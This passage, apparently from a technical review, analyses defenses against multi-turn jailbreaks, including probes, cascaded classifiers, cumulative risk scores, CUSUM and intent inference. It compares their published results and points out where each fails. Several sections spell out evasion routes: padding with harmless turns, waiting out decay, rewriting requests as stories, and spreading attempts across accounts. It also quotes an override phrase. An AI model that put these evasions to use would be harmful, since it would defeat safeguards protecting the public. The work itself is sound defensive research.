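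Combining scores helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. The large classifier's ranking of attacks agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, and adding the probe to the large classifier reduced successful attacks more than adding the small classifier did. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure success, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. But equal weights worked nearly as well, so this is unlikely to explain the improvement.

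*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be true for people who write prompts by hand, but it is less certain for automated attacks, which can keep changing a prompt until it gets through.

### Results for the four systems

The compute figures below are relative to the older design with separate classifiers.

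| System | Compute | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, mainly because the probe forwards only about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic estimates the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

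Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. It did not yield answers to all eight questions. Because they found only one, the true rate of high-risk vulnerabilities could be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, the upper end of a 95% interval and above the older design's 0.0187. Participants sent about 114 queries an hour, so many of the 198,000 attempts probably came from scripts that tried small variations.

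Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading criteria for practice, and increased the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so if anything, the later systems faced a harder test.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or about one request in 2,000, comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. During that month the system judged real requests without acting on them. Anthropic reports an 87% drop relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the team's own rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer requests than the final system. These differences are hard to interpret because the figures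 come from different periods.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported that one attack got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, while reducing the protected models' capabilities by less than 5%. According to a preliminary analysis by Anthropic in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), probes may resist this attack better than classifiers that read text.

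The sample was only 25 prompts, but even in the lowest result, 23 of them got through. The vulnerability rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing systems against similar attackers, but they are a poor guide to how well a system would resist the best available attack. The result is also evidence against the hope that successful attacks will leave the model too impaired to be useful.

None of these tests measured gradual escalation separately. Participants could use any strategy, but the target was always a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, and the results don't separate attacks by type or number of turns. An exchange classifier should have an advantage against Crescendo because it reads the chatbot's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. But it was developed to counter disguised answers and scattered questions, both of which can fit in a single prompt and reply.

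### How probes for Gemini handle escalation

Google DeepMind ran a more direct test. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of their test sets contains synthetic conversations that start with harmless or ambiguous security questions and escalate to openly malicious requests. Another contains conversations that develop similarly but stay harmless. The published rates imply that the two sets contain 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations.

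They also hid short malicious requests in computer code, producing inputs of up to about a million tokens. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to act as a classifier:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Escalating attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Attacks in long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
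| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The probe that averages all tokens missed almost every attack in a long input because the other tokens diluted the attack's signal. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it did little better.

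The windowed version, which the researchers selected for their further experiments, calculates a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. The actual probe combines ten sets of these weights. Text outside the window can't dilute the result. The probe missed 3.0% of the attacks in long inputs, although the researchers trained it only on much shorter ones. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3%, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

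Escalation was harder to fix. The windowed probe missed 26.3% of the escalating attacks, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, even though its training data included escalating conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 35 escalating attacks compared with the probe's 68, but it flagged 12 of the 61 harmless conversations compared with the probe's 7. With so few harmless conversations, the difference in false positives could easily be due to chance.

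The threshold may be part of the problem. Kramár and colleagues chose it using only short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. By contrast, the linear probe with a running average missed only 5.4% of escalating attacks, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, which would make it unusable for people who work in security.

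The windows may also contribute, because if the evidence of an attack lies in how the conversation develops, there may be no ten tokens that stand out. The activations in each window reflect the earlier conversation, but not always in a form that the probe has learned to use. Husieva and Alvarez found something similar in smaller models, where directions derived from single prompts separated harmful conversations from harmless ones less reliably than directions derived from the final turns of multi-turn attacks. A team that wants to catch escalation should therefore include many kinds of escalating conversation in the probe's training data.

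These results don't apply directly to Anthropic's probe. Kramár and colleagues used activations from one layer, while Anthropic's probe uses all layers. They also checked only the user's latest message, before the model responded. Their linear probe with a running average resembles an earlier Anthropic design, but they trained it without the softmax-weighted loss, which penalizes false alarms heavily.

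Both teams found that probes work well in a cascade. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases their probe was least sure about, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Neither component was robust to disguised requests. When a language model rewrote the short attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

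### What the laboratories use now

Probes have moved quickly from research into products. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation-reading classifiers to its defenses against cyberattacks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Anthropic protects Claude Opus 5 against cyber misuse with a probe that passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier.

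Cybersecurity is harder for these systems than weapons of mass destruction, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to block a wide "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow, such as requests to look for software flaws that other tools can already find. For now, the refusal rate for cybersecurity questions therefore probably can't be as low as the 0.05% for weapons questions, at least for users who work in security.

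The laboratories also use safeguards other than real-time classifiers. A risk report by Anthropic lists such classifiers alongside offline monitoring, access controls and a bug-bounty program. These other measures matter because an exchange classifier reads only one conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps from several sessions, accounts and products. An attacker could ask for one part of a harmful program on Monday and another in a separate conversation on Thursday, and even a classifier that read either conversation perfectly might not detect the plan.

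OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from several conversations, and that its monitors read more context for users it considers high-risk. The system card also reports that Astra resists multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier models, but OpenAI ran those tests without its production classifiers, so the results don't measure how many gradual attacks the classifiers would catch.

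## Adding up risk over the turns

An operator whose classifier already scores each turn can combine those scores into a cumulative risk score, a single number per conversation that is updated every turn. This takes almost no computation, and the operator doesn't have to replace the classifier with one that reads whole conversations. How well it works depends on the rule for combining the scores and on whether the turns of an attack score any higher than ordinary ones.

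### Maximum, average and sum

The table applies four simple rules to invented scores:

| Conversation | Turn scores | Maximum | Average | Sum | Decayed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant request after a harmless chat | 0.05 nineteen times, then 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Gradual escalation | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| Steady pressure | 0.3 eight times | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 1.25 |
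| Harmless chat with one odd message | 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Long harmless chat | 0.1 twenty times | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.49 |

Taking the maximum of the turns' risk scores is the same as flagging a conversation when any turn crosses the threshold. It catches a blatant request but ranks an odd, harmless message above eight turns of steady pressure. With the average, a blatant request barely raises the conversation's score. The plain sum grows with length, so it ranks a long harmless chat above a short escalating attack.

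A decayed sum shrinks the old total by a fixed fraction before adding each new score:

$$D_t = \lambda D_{t-1} + s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of turn $t$, and the table uses $\lambda = 0.8$. If every turn scores $s$, the total approaches $s/(1-\lambda)$, or $5s$, so the long harmless chat cannot exceed 0.5. In this table, the decayed sum is the only rule that ranks all three attacks above both harmless chats. But an attacker can defeat it by waiting, because ten turns with scores near zero reduce the old total to about 11% of its value.

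The average has a limit that no choice of weights can remove. If $M$ is the highest turn score and the weights $w_i$ are positive, then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i M}{\sum_i w_i} = M$$

When every turn has the same score, the average is that score, so twenty turns at 0.5 average 0.5, the same as one turn.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) rejects averaging because of its results on nine handwritten attacks. A weighted average scored five of them between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, although every user message in those five contained a suspicious phrase. An operator could catch these attacks by lowering the threshold. The more serious problem is that an average doesn't rise as suspicious turns accumulate, and it falls when the attacker adds harmless ones.

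### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative is designed for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect each request. It doesn't use a language model to score messages, but searches each user message for fixed patterns in several categories, such as "you are now in developer mode" (role confusion, weight 0.5) and "admin said it was ok" (deferred authority, weight 0.3). A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

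The score for the conversation is

$$\text{score} = \text{peak} + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1) + \text{bonuses}$$

where the peak is the highest turn score, $m$ is the number of turns that match any pattern, $n$ is the number of turns scored, and $c$ is the number of different categories matched. If nothing matches, the category term is zero. The total can't go above 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7.

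For four turns that each match role confusion, the peak is 0.5, the ratio is 4/4, and there is only one category:

$$0.5 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0 = 0.95$$

The proxy blocks this conversation, although its average is only 0.5. If only the last of four turns matches a pattern, with a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41, and the proxy allows the request.

However, the persistence term is a ratio, so twenty turns at 0.5 also score 0.95, as do two. A single turn would too, but the scorer starts only when a conversation has at least two user messages. Beyond that minimum, the formula has the same fault that Corll finds in averaging, because a longer run of suspicious turns doesn't raise the score.

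The ratio also makes padding effective. If an attacker opens with six harmless messages and then sends four that match role confusion, the score reaches only 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68. The proxy would block the fifth matching message, but only after four attempts.

The formula isn't suitable for an ordinary classifier's output either. It counts any turn with a score above zero as a match, and a classifier that outputs probabilities gives even harmless turns a small positive score. The ratio would then always be 1, and the formula would just add 0.45 to the maximum. An operator would have to set a minimum score for a turn to count.

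### What the composed attacks test

In the main test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks, or 90.8%, and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%. All the false alarms came from 10,000 real WildChat conversations, in which people role-played, wrote fiction or discussed what AI can do.

The attacks are much less realistic than the harmless conversations. Corll made 579 of them by combining 5,529 sentences from WildJailbreak, a collection of single adversarial prompts, and the other nine were the handwritten ones. The sentences belonged to the same categories the detector looks for, so high recall was likely from the start. A real attacker could use different wording that the detector wouldn't match.

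The attacks are also very uniform. When the persistence factor rose from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%. A conversation that matches a 0.3 pattern at every turn scores 0.675 with the lower factor and 0.700 with the higher one, so a group of attacks crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would be more varied, so recall would probably change more smoothly.

The test data may also have been used for tuning. Corll says the results come from 20% of the data, held out from tuning. But the test set has 10,654 conversations, which is the total for all the data sets listed, and the chart used to choose the persistence factor has the same number of attacks and harmless conversations as the test set.

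Neither the formula nor the older weighted average caught any of the attacks in SafeMTData, which Corll describes as Crescendo-style. These attacks use ordinary language and contain none of the suspicious phrases, so each turn scores zero and the total is also zero. Corll left them out of the main results as beyond the method's scope. For an operator, the 0% matters at least as much as the 90.8%, because gradual escalation is a major reason to score whole conversations.

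A proxy like this runs in microseconds, so it can still be a useful filter for repeated, recognizable attempts to manipulate a model, but it needs to run alongside a classifier that can recognize what a conversation is about.

### Evidence above a baseline

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 for detecting a change in a series of measurements. It compares each measurement with what is normal and adds up the differences. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect conversations moving toward a jailbreak.

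They first convert each turn's risk $r_t$ to log-odds, $\Lambda_t = \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$. A risk of 0.5 becomes 0, and lower risks become negative. The running sum is then

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

where $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a chosen level.

Suppose the baseline is −2, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.12, and the alarm level is 3. The gradual escalation from the first table then gives:

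| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Above baseline | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 1.59 | **3.36** |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 5.36 |

The alarm sounds at the third turn, even though none of the first three turns has a risk above 0.5. A classifier that judged each turn separately with a threshold of 0.5 would not have raised the alarm until the fourth.

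Several moderately risky turns in a row also set off the alarm. Each turn with a risk of 0.3 adds 1.15, so the third brings the sum to 3.46. A single turn with a risk of 0.9 is also enough, because it adds 4.2. Twenty turns at 0.1 leave the sum at zero, since each is slightly below the baseline.

The zero in the formula keeps harmless turns from making the sum negative. Without it, nineteen turns at 0.05 would bring the sum to about −18, and an attacker could then make a long series of risky requests before the alarm sounded. Harmless turns between risky ones still help the attacker, though. If turns at 0.3 alternate with turns at 0.05, each pair raises the sum by only 0.21, and the alarm doesn't sound until the tenth risky turn.

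The baseline needs to be chosen more carefully than it is in the paper. If it equals the harmless average, harmless turns are as likely to push the sum up as down, but the sum can't go below zero, so it tends to drift upward. For example, if harmless log-odds vary randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1, the sum averages about 1.3 after five turns and 3.4 after 25. Long harmless conversations would then often set off an alarm with a threshold of 3. An operator can prevent this by setting the baseline somewhat above the harmless average, but this makes detection slower. In Yan and colleagues' main benchmark, attacks average only about five turns and harmless conversations are of similar length, so their tests would hardly reveal the problem.

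Adding log-odds is also easiest to justify when each score is separate evidence. Yan and colleagues calculate each turn's risk score from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B after it has read the conversation so far. One suspicious message can therefore raise the scores of several later turns, and CUSUM counts the same evidence each time.

### Looking a few turns ahead

When the sum is high but still below the alarm level, Yan and colleagues' system, SafeDream, tries to estimate where the conversation could go next. It does this in three steps:

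1. It picks three user messages at random from the attacks in its training data. A small model predicts how each message would change a list of 69 numbers that represents the safety of the conversation. The system converts these predictions to risks and continues the running sum. It repeats this eight times.
2. It does the same with messages from harmless conversations.
3. It subtracts the average final sum of the harmless futures from that of the attack futures. A large gap sets off an early alarm.

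The system doesn't generate any text, so this adds less than 100 milliseconds. But it chooses each message independently, while a real attacker bases each one on the previous reply.

Yan and colleagues measure how early an alarm comes by its detection lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. Their main benchmark was XGuard-Train, for which GPT-4o wrote harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. They removed parts of the system and tested it again:

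| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | Average lead, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without looking ahead | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Attack futures only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |

The comparison with harmless futures seems worthwhile, since removing it more than tripled the false alarms. CUSUM's benefit is less certain. Without it, the system caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but also flagged more harmless conversations. A stricter threshold on single turns could have cut the false alarms too. Showing that adding up evidence helps would require comparing the versions at the same false-positive rate.

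Removing look-ahead raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 10.2%. This is odd because, under the published rule, look-ahead can only add alarms, so removing it should lower the rate or leave it unchanged. The risk scores or thresholds must have changed as well, perhaps because predicted futures are also used to train the risk scorer. Some of the drop in recall may have the same cause.

On two other benchmarks, the average leads were 1.20 and 1.06 turns, with false-positive rates of 6.6% and 8.0%. These leads depend heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. In the main results, a reply counted as harmful if at least two of three classifiers labeled it so. On XGuard-Train, the alarm came an average of 1.54 turns early when all three had to agree, but 1.53 turns late under the most cautious definition, when one was enough.

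In the main results, SafeDream had the longest lead of nine methods. It also ranked first under the other two definitions, which Yan and colleagues applied to only five of the methods. But these comparisons favor SafeDream. It reads the conversation before the chatbot replies, while at least one of the guard models, WildGuard, judged the reply, and even a perfect reply checker could only have a lead of zero. SafeDream had also trained on conversations from the same collections. Its AUROC of 0.908 was only slightly above the 0.895 of TARS, a method that trains the chatbot itself to refuse.

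An average false-positive rate near 8% would also be too high for blocking ordinary users, though it might be acceptable for choosing which conversations to check more carefully.

### Drift, disclosure and growing compliance

A turn can contribute to harm without looking risky at all, for example by revealing one more fact about a person. Mishra and colleagues therefore track changes in the conversation instead of adding up scores for harmful content. They use three signals:

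- Topic drift is the distance between the user's stated aim and a summary of the current conversation. The system turns both into vectors and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1.
- Accumulated information measures how much the chatbot has revealed about people, organizations and places. More sensitive facts count for more, and each subject's contribution also depends on the square of the share of its known attributes. Knowing half of a person's attributes therefore gives a factor of 0.25, and knowing all of them gives 1.
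- Growing compliance is the rate at which refusals decline over the last six turns. If the chatbot refuses three times and then complies three times, the slope of the refusals is −0.26 per turn, so the signal is 0.26.

The simplest version rescales drift and compliance, then takes a weighted average of all three signals, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The learned version, CRA-Net, feeds the signals and five other features, such as the length of the reply and the turn number, into a small recurrent network like the one in *DeepContext*.

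Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 synthetic conversations, each with eight user messages. Half are attacks, and every attack has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. They held out 240 conversations for testing, then repeated the experiment with paraphrased text:

| Version | AUROC, original text | False-positive rate, original text | AUROC, paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|
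| Weighted average | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 |
| Weighted average without drift | 0.672 | 60.8% | – |
| Weighted average without information | 0.629 | 39.2% | – |
| Weighted average without compliance | 0.598 | 66.7% | – |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 |
| CRA-Net without length penalty | 0.881 | 45.0% | 0.931 |
| CRA-Net with attack-type penalty | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 |

The false-positive rates are for a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks in separate validation data. The penalties discourage the network from encoding conversation length or attack type, which it could otherwise use as shortcuts.

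The weighted average is barely better than guessing, and leaving out either drift or accumulated information improves it. This is because the signals help detect some attacks but score others as less risky than harmless conversations. The weighted average had an AUROC of 0.985 on harmful requests split into pieces and 1.000 on repeated pressure, but only 0.159 on attempts to collect facts about a person. The harmless counterparts of those attempts asked about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the answers contained many names and places, so the system measured more disclosure in them than in attempts to profile a private person.

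The compliance signal may fail partly because it detects refusals with a list of keywords. Mishra and colleagues found that its output agreed with Llama Guard 3's safety labels on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts. Although a refusal differs from a safety label, agreement this low is a reason to replace the keyword list before using the signal.

The learned version did much better, but it seems to have memorized some of the wording, since paraphrasing the text lowered its AUROC from 0.993 to 0.829. The length penalty improved the score on the original text but lowered it on the paraphrases, so this ablation doesn't reliably show whether the penalty helps. The attack-type penalty gave the most stable result.

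### A new kind of attack and a new set of people

Mishra and colleagues also tested CRA-Net on types of attack left out of its training. When it was trained on two types, its AUROC on the third was 1.000 for repeated pressure, 0.447 for split-up requests and 0.000 for collecting personal facts. After they added two new types and paraphrased the text, training on four types gave an average AUROC of 0.628 on the fifth, but split-up requests and collecting personal facts still scored below 0.5. The network has therefore learned particular patterns of attack, and it can rank an unfamiliar attack as safer than ordinary conversation.

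Its score on human-written attacks is therefore surprising. CRA-Net was trained only on synthetic conversations, but it had an AUROC of 0.919 (95% interval 0.890 to 0.943) on the CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats that Mishra and colleagues also used to test guard models. The version with the attack-type penalty had an AUROC of 0.929.

The simple weighted average scored 0.063 on the same set, far worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would give 1 − 0.063 = 0.937, higher than either learned version. The likely reason is topic drift. ShareGPT users changed the subject freely while the attackers stayed on one topic, so flagging conversations that stay on one topic would separate the two groups very well. It would still be a bad safety rule, because it would flag anyone who asked three questions about the same subject.

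The 0.919 is therefore weak evidence that CRA-Net recognizes accumulated harm. A stronger test would use harmless conversations that stay on the attackers' subjects.

The threshold is also a practical problem. With five attack types, the version with the attack-type penalty flagged all 1,000 ShareGPT conversations at a threshold of 0.476. At 0.492, it flagged none of them and caught every attack in the synthetic test. A small change in users' behavior could move scores by 0.016 and take the classifier from no false alarms to flagging every conversation. The reported false-positive rates also conflict. For an earlier version of the same model, the rate on ShareGPT is 0% in the text but 60% in the table.

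### The shape of a conversation's path

Topic drift uses only the stated aim and the current state. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) uses the conversation's whole path from start to end. It turns each message into a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions, so a conversation becomes a series of steps between points.

Several measures describe the path's shape. Its length $L$ is the sum of all the steps, its displacement $D$ is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, and its directness is roughly $D/L$. Directness is about 1 when the conversation moves in a straight line and 0 when it ends where it started. Other measures describe when unusual jumps occur and how long the path keeps moving in one direction.

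Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. They trained simple classifiers to predict from an attack's path whether it would succeed. The data contain no ordinary conversations, so the results don't measure how well the classifiers would detect an attack in normal traffic.

The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but mostly by measuring conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3 turns (a turn is a user message and its reply), while failed attacks continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the input made no difference, because a path with more steps is usually longer.

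To remove this shortcut, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC then fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and it was 0.61 with only the first two turns. The signal is weak, but it is above chance even early in the conversation. Llama Guard 4 was at chance with the first four turns, though it is designed to recognize harmful text, not to predict whether an attack will work.

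The restriction also removed most of the successful attacks. Judging from the percentages, about 5,240 attacks succeeded in the full set and 640 in the smaller one, so the results cover only about one in eight successful attacks, all of them slow. A path-based monitor might do better or worse on quick attacks.

An operator could use the shape of the path as one input among many, but it is much too weak to justify blocking users by itself. Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary conversations may wander more than attacks do.

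### Escalation or repeated tries

Many of these methods assume that an attack builds up over time. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, question this. According to Corll, they found that a multi-turn jailbreak is roughly equivalent to trying a single-turn attack again and again, and that the chance of success after $k$ tries follows

$$S(k) = A - B\,e^{-ck}$$

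This is the kind of curve that independent tries would produce. If each try works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries works is

$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-e^{-ck}, \qquad c=-\ln(1-p)$$

With $p = 20\%$, an attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding within five tries and an 89% chance within ten. If some requests never work, $A$ is below 1.

The curve alone can't settle the question, because an attack that makes real progress with each turn could also have a success rate that rises quickly and then levels off. If the tries were independent, the chance of an unsafe answer would stay the same from one message to the next. In Sheoran and Hao's medical conversations, that chance more than doubled for GPT-4.1-mini and fell sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so earlier turns evidently mattered there. Repetition may explain much, but not all, of the success of multi-turn attacks.

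If repetition matters, a detector that requires rising scores will miss many attacks. Four attempts might each score 0.3. Corll's formula adds a bonus for three or more strictly increasing scores, which wouldn't apply here, but a decayed sum or CUSUM would still grow. The ratio in the peak-plus-accumulation formula is a poor measure of repetition because it doesn't count the attempts.

Corll handles repetition separately. The scorer compares the three-word sequences in consecutive user messages, and counts two messages as similar if more than half of the sequences found in either one appear in both. Three similar pairs in a row add 0.7 to the score, which is enough to block the request even if nothing else is suspicious. This would catch an attacker who makes small edits to a long prompt, but would miss one who rewrites the request completely. It could also block a student who pastes four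 drafts of the same essay and asks for comments.

A safer rule would count repetition only when the request is already suspicious or the chatbot has refused it. The count also has to include the refused attempts that a Crescendo attacker deletes. Ozmen and Majumdar's recorded paths leave out these attempts.

An attacker can also spread repeated tries across conversations. If each try is nearly independent, the attacker loses little by opening a new chat every time, and doing so resets any score kept for a single conversation. To count those attempts, the operator has to keep a record for each user, which reduces users' privacy because more data is stored, and can still miss an attacker with several accounts. Gradual escalation is harder to spread out, because the attacker would have to rebuild the context in each new chat.

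## Inferring what the user is trying to obtain

A cumulative score can only add up the harm visible in each turn. If an attacker splits a harmful project into five harmless-looking questions, each question scores near zero and so does the total. A classifier can instead infer the goal that best explains all five questions, then evaluate that goal.

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) notes that a person can easily guess when two unrelated questions might serve one malicious aim, and claims that language models of the time could not. Newer models can do this to some extent, and most of the systems described here are language models instructed or trained to try.

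### From a list of questions to a goal

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Gather the requests. The list should include everything the user has asked for, including requests that the chatbot refused.
2. Resolve references to earlier turns. "Do the same for the second one" has to become a complete request, which usually requires the chatbot's replies.
3. Propose goals that would explain the whole list, including at least one innocent goal. A model that looks only for a harmful explanation will often find one that fits.
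4. Judge what someone could do with all the answers together, including the one the chatbot is about to give.

Suppose a user asks these five invented questions:

1. In which weeks do most families go on vacation?
2. What makes a house look empty from the street?
3. How long will the post office hold mail?
4. Do lamps on timers look convincing from outside?
5. Do neighbors usually notice when something is wrong next door?

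A homeowner who is about to leave for two weeks might ask all five. So might a burglar who is looking for an empty house. If both are equally likely to ask them, the questions provide no evidence about which one is typing. The next message might, and Bayes' rule gives the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{burglar} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{homeowner} \mid \text{message})} = \frac{P(\text{burglar})}{P(\text{homeowner})} \times \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{burglar})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{homeowner})}$$

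Assume that one in 1,000 of these users is a burglar and the rest are homeowners. With invented probabilities for three possible next messages, the results are:

| Next message | Homeowner would send it | Burglar would send it | Chance that the user is a burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which timer should I buy for my hallway lamp? | 20% | 1% | 0.005% |
| How can I tell if the people at number 14 have left yet? | 0.5% | 20% | 4% |
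| How do I get into number 14 without the neighbors noticing? | 0.001% | 10% | 91% |

A burglar is 40 times as likely as another user to send the second message, but the user still probably isn't a burglar, because burglars are rare. Perhaps he wants to return a ladder. A language model that classifies whether a conversation looks malicious may not take this rarity into account, so it can easily overestimate the chance that the user is a burglar.

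### A monitor that rereads the sequence

The simplest method is to have a language model reread the conversation after each request and decide whether the requests together serve a harmful task. In June 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors for decomposition attacks.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later tested such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They gave AI agents exercises from hacking competitions, which they treated as forbidden for the test, and used GPT-4.1-mini to tell this work apart from ordinary programming. When an attack split an exercise into smaller steps but kept them in one conversation, the monitor caught essentially every case at modest false-positive rates.

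That is a much better result than most classifiers get on gradual attacks, but the task was probably easier. An agent's transcript contains the commands it runs and their output, which reveal the purpose of the work more clearly than a few questions in a chat do. The reported false-positive rate at this level of detection is 5% per session, which is too high for blocking ordinary users.

### Turning intent into a number

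Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, combine inferred intent with a running score. After each exchange, a language model classifies the user's intent and produces a risk score, $I_t$. Other checks look for patterns such as a change of subject or prohibited content, and produce a second score, $P_t$. The running total is

$$R_t = \alpha R_{t-1} + \beta I_t + \gamma P_t$$

The system warns the user when the total reaches 1.65 and blocks the conversation at 2.475.

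In one worked example, a conversation opens with a story about a world where robots are called "immigrants". The intent score is 4 and the pattern score is 0.6, which gives a total of 2.12, and the system issues a warning. The next exchange describes trafficking and evading the police. The intent score rises to 5, the total reaches 3.256, and the system blocks the conversation.

If the total starts at zero, these figures fit weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which leave only 9% of an exchange's contribution after two more exchanges. If a user's exchanges all had an intent score of 3 and no suspicious patterns, the total would approach 1.5/0.7, or 2.14. The system would keep warning this user but never block the conversation. The system carries forward a number and not the user's goal, so it works much like the decayed sums used with ordinary classifiers.

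The paper gives no overall recall or false-positive rate. An ordinary guard model might also have caught the example, since the second exchange describes crimes openly. Kulkarni and Namer found that errors of 10–15% in the weights or thresholds could cause too many false alarms or let attacks through, so an operator would have to tune the system carefully for each service.

### Connecting messages through what they mention

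*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, which builds a graph of the conversation. The nodes are the user's messages and the entities (people, things or ideas) they mention, and links join each message to its entities. If the first and fifth messages mention the same data breach, they are connected through it. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, then classifies the newest message.

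The system also makes a rough guess at the goal. It combines the user's messages into a single vector, finds the most similar short question in a labeled collection, and adds that question to the graph with its label, harmful or benign. Huang and colleagues tested G-Guard with and without this lookup on conversations they had built from JailbreakBench questions. The false-positive rates are estimates from their accuracy, precision and recall:

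| Version | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 71% | 52% | 66% |
| Graph and lookup | 79% | 75% | 26% |

The lookup helped mainly by reducing false alarms, though G-Guard still flagged about a quarter of the harmless messages.

The improvement may not carry over to new attacks. The labeled questions came from the same sources as the test conversations, which the researchers made by expanding single questions into several. The lookup may therefore often have found the question a conversation was made from, along with its correct label. G-Guard also scored 100% on conversations from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, but that test seems to include no harmless cases, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

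### Writing out the reasoning

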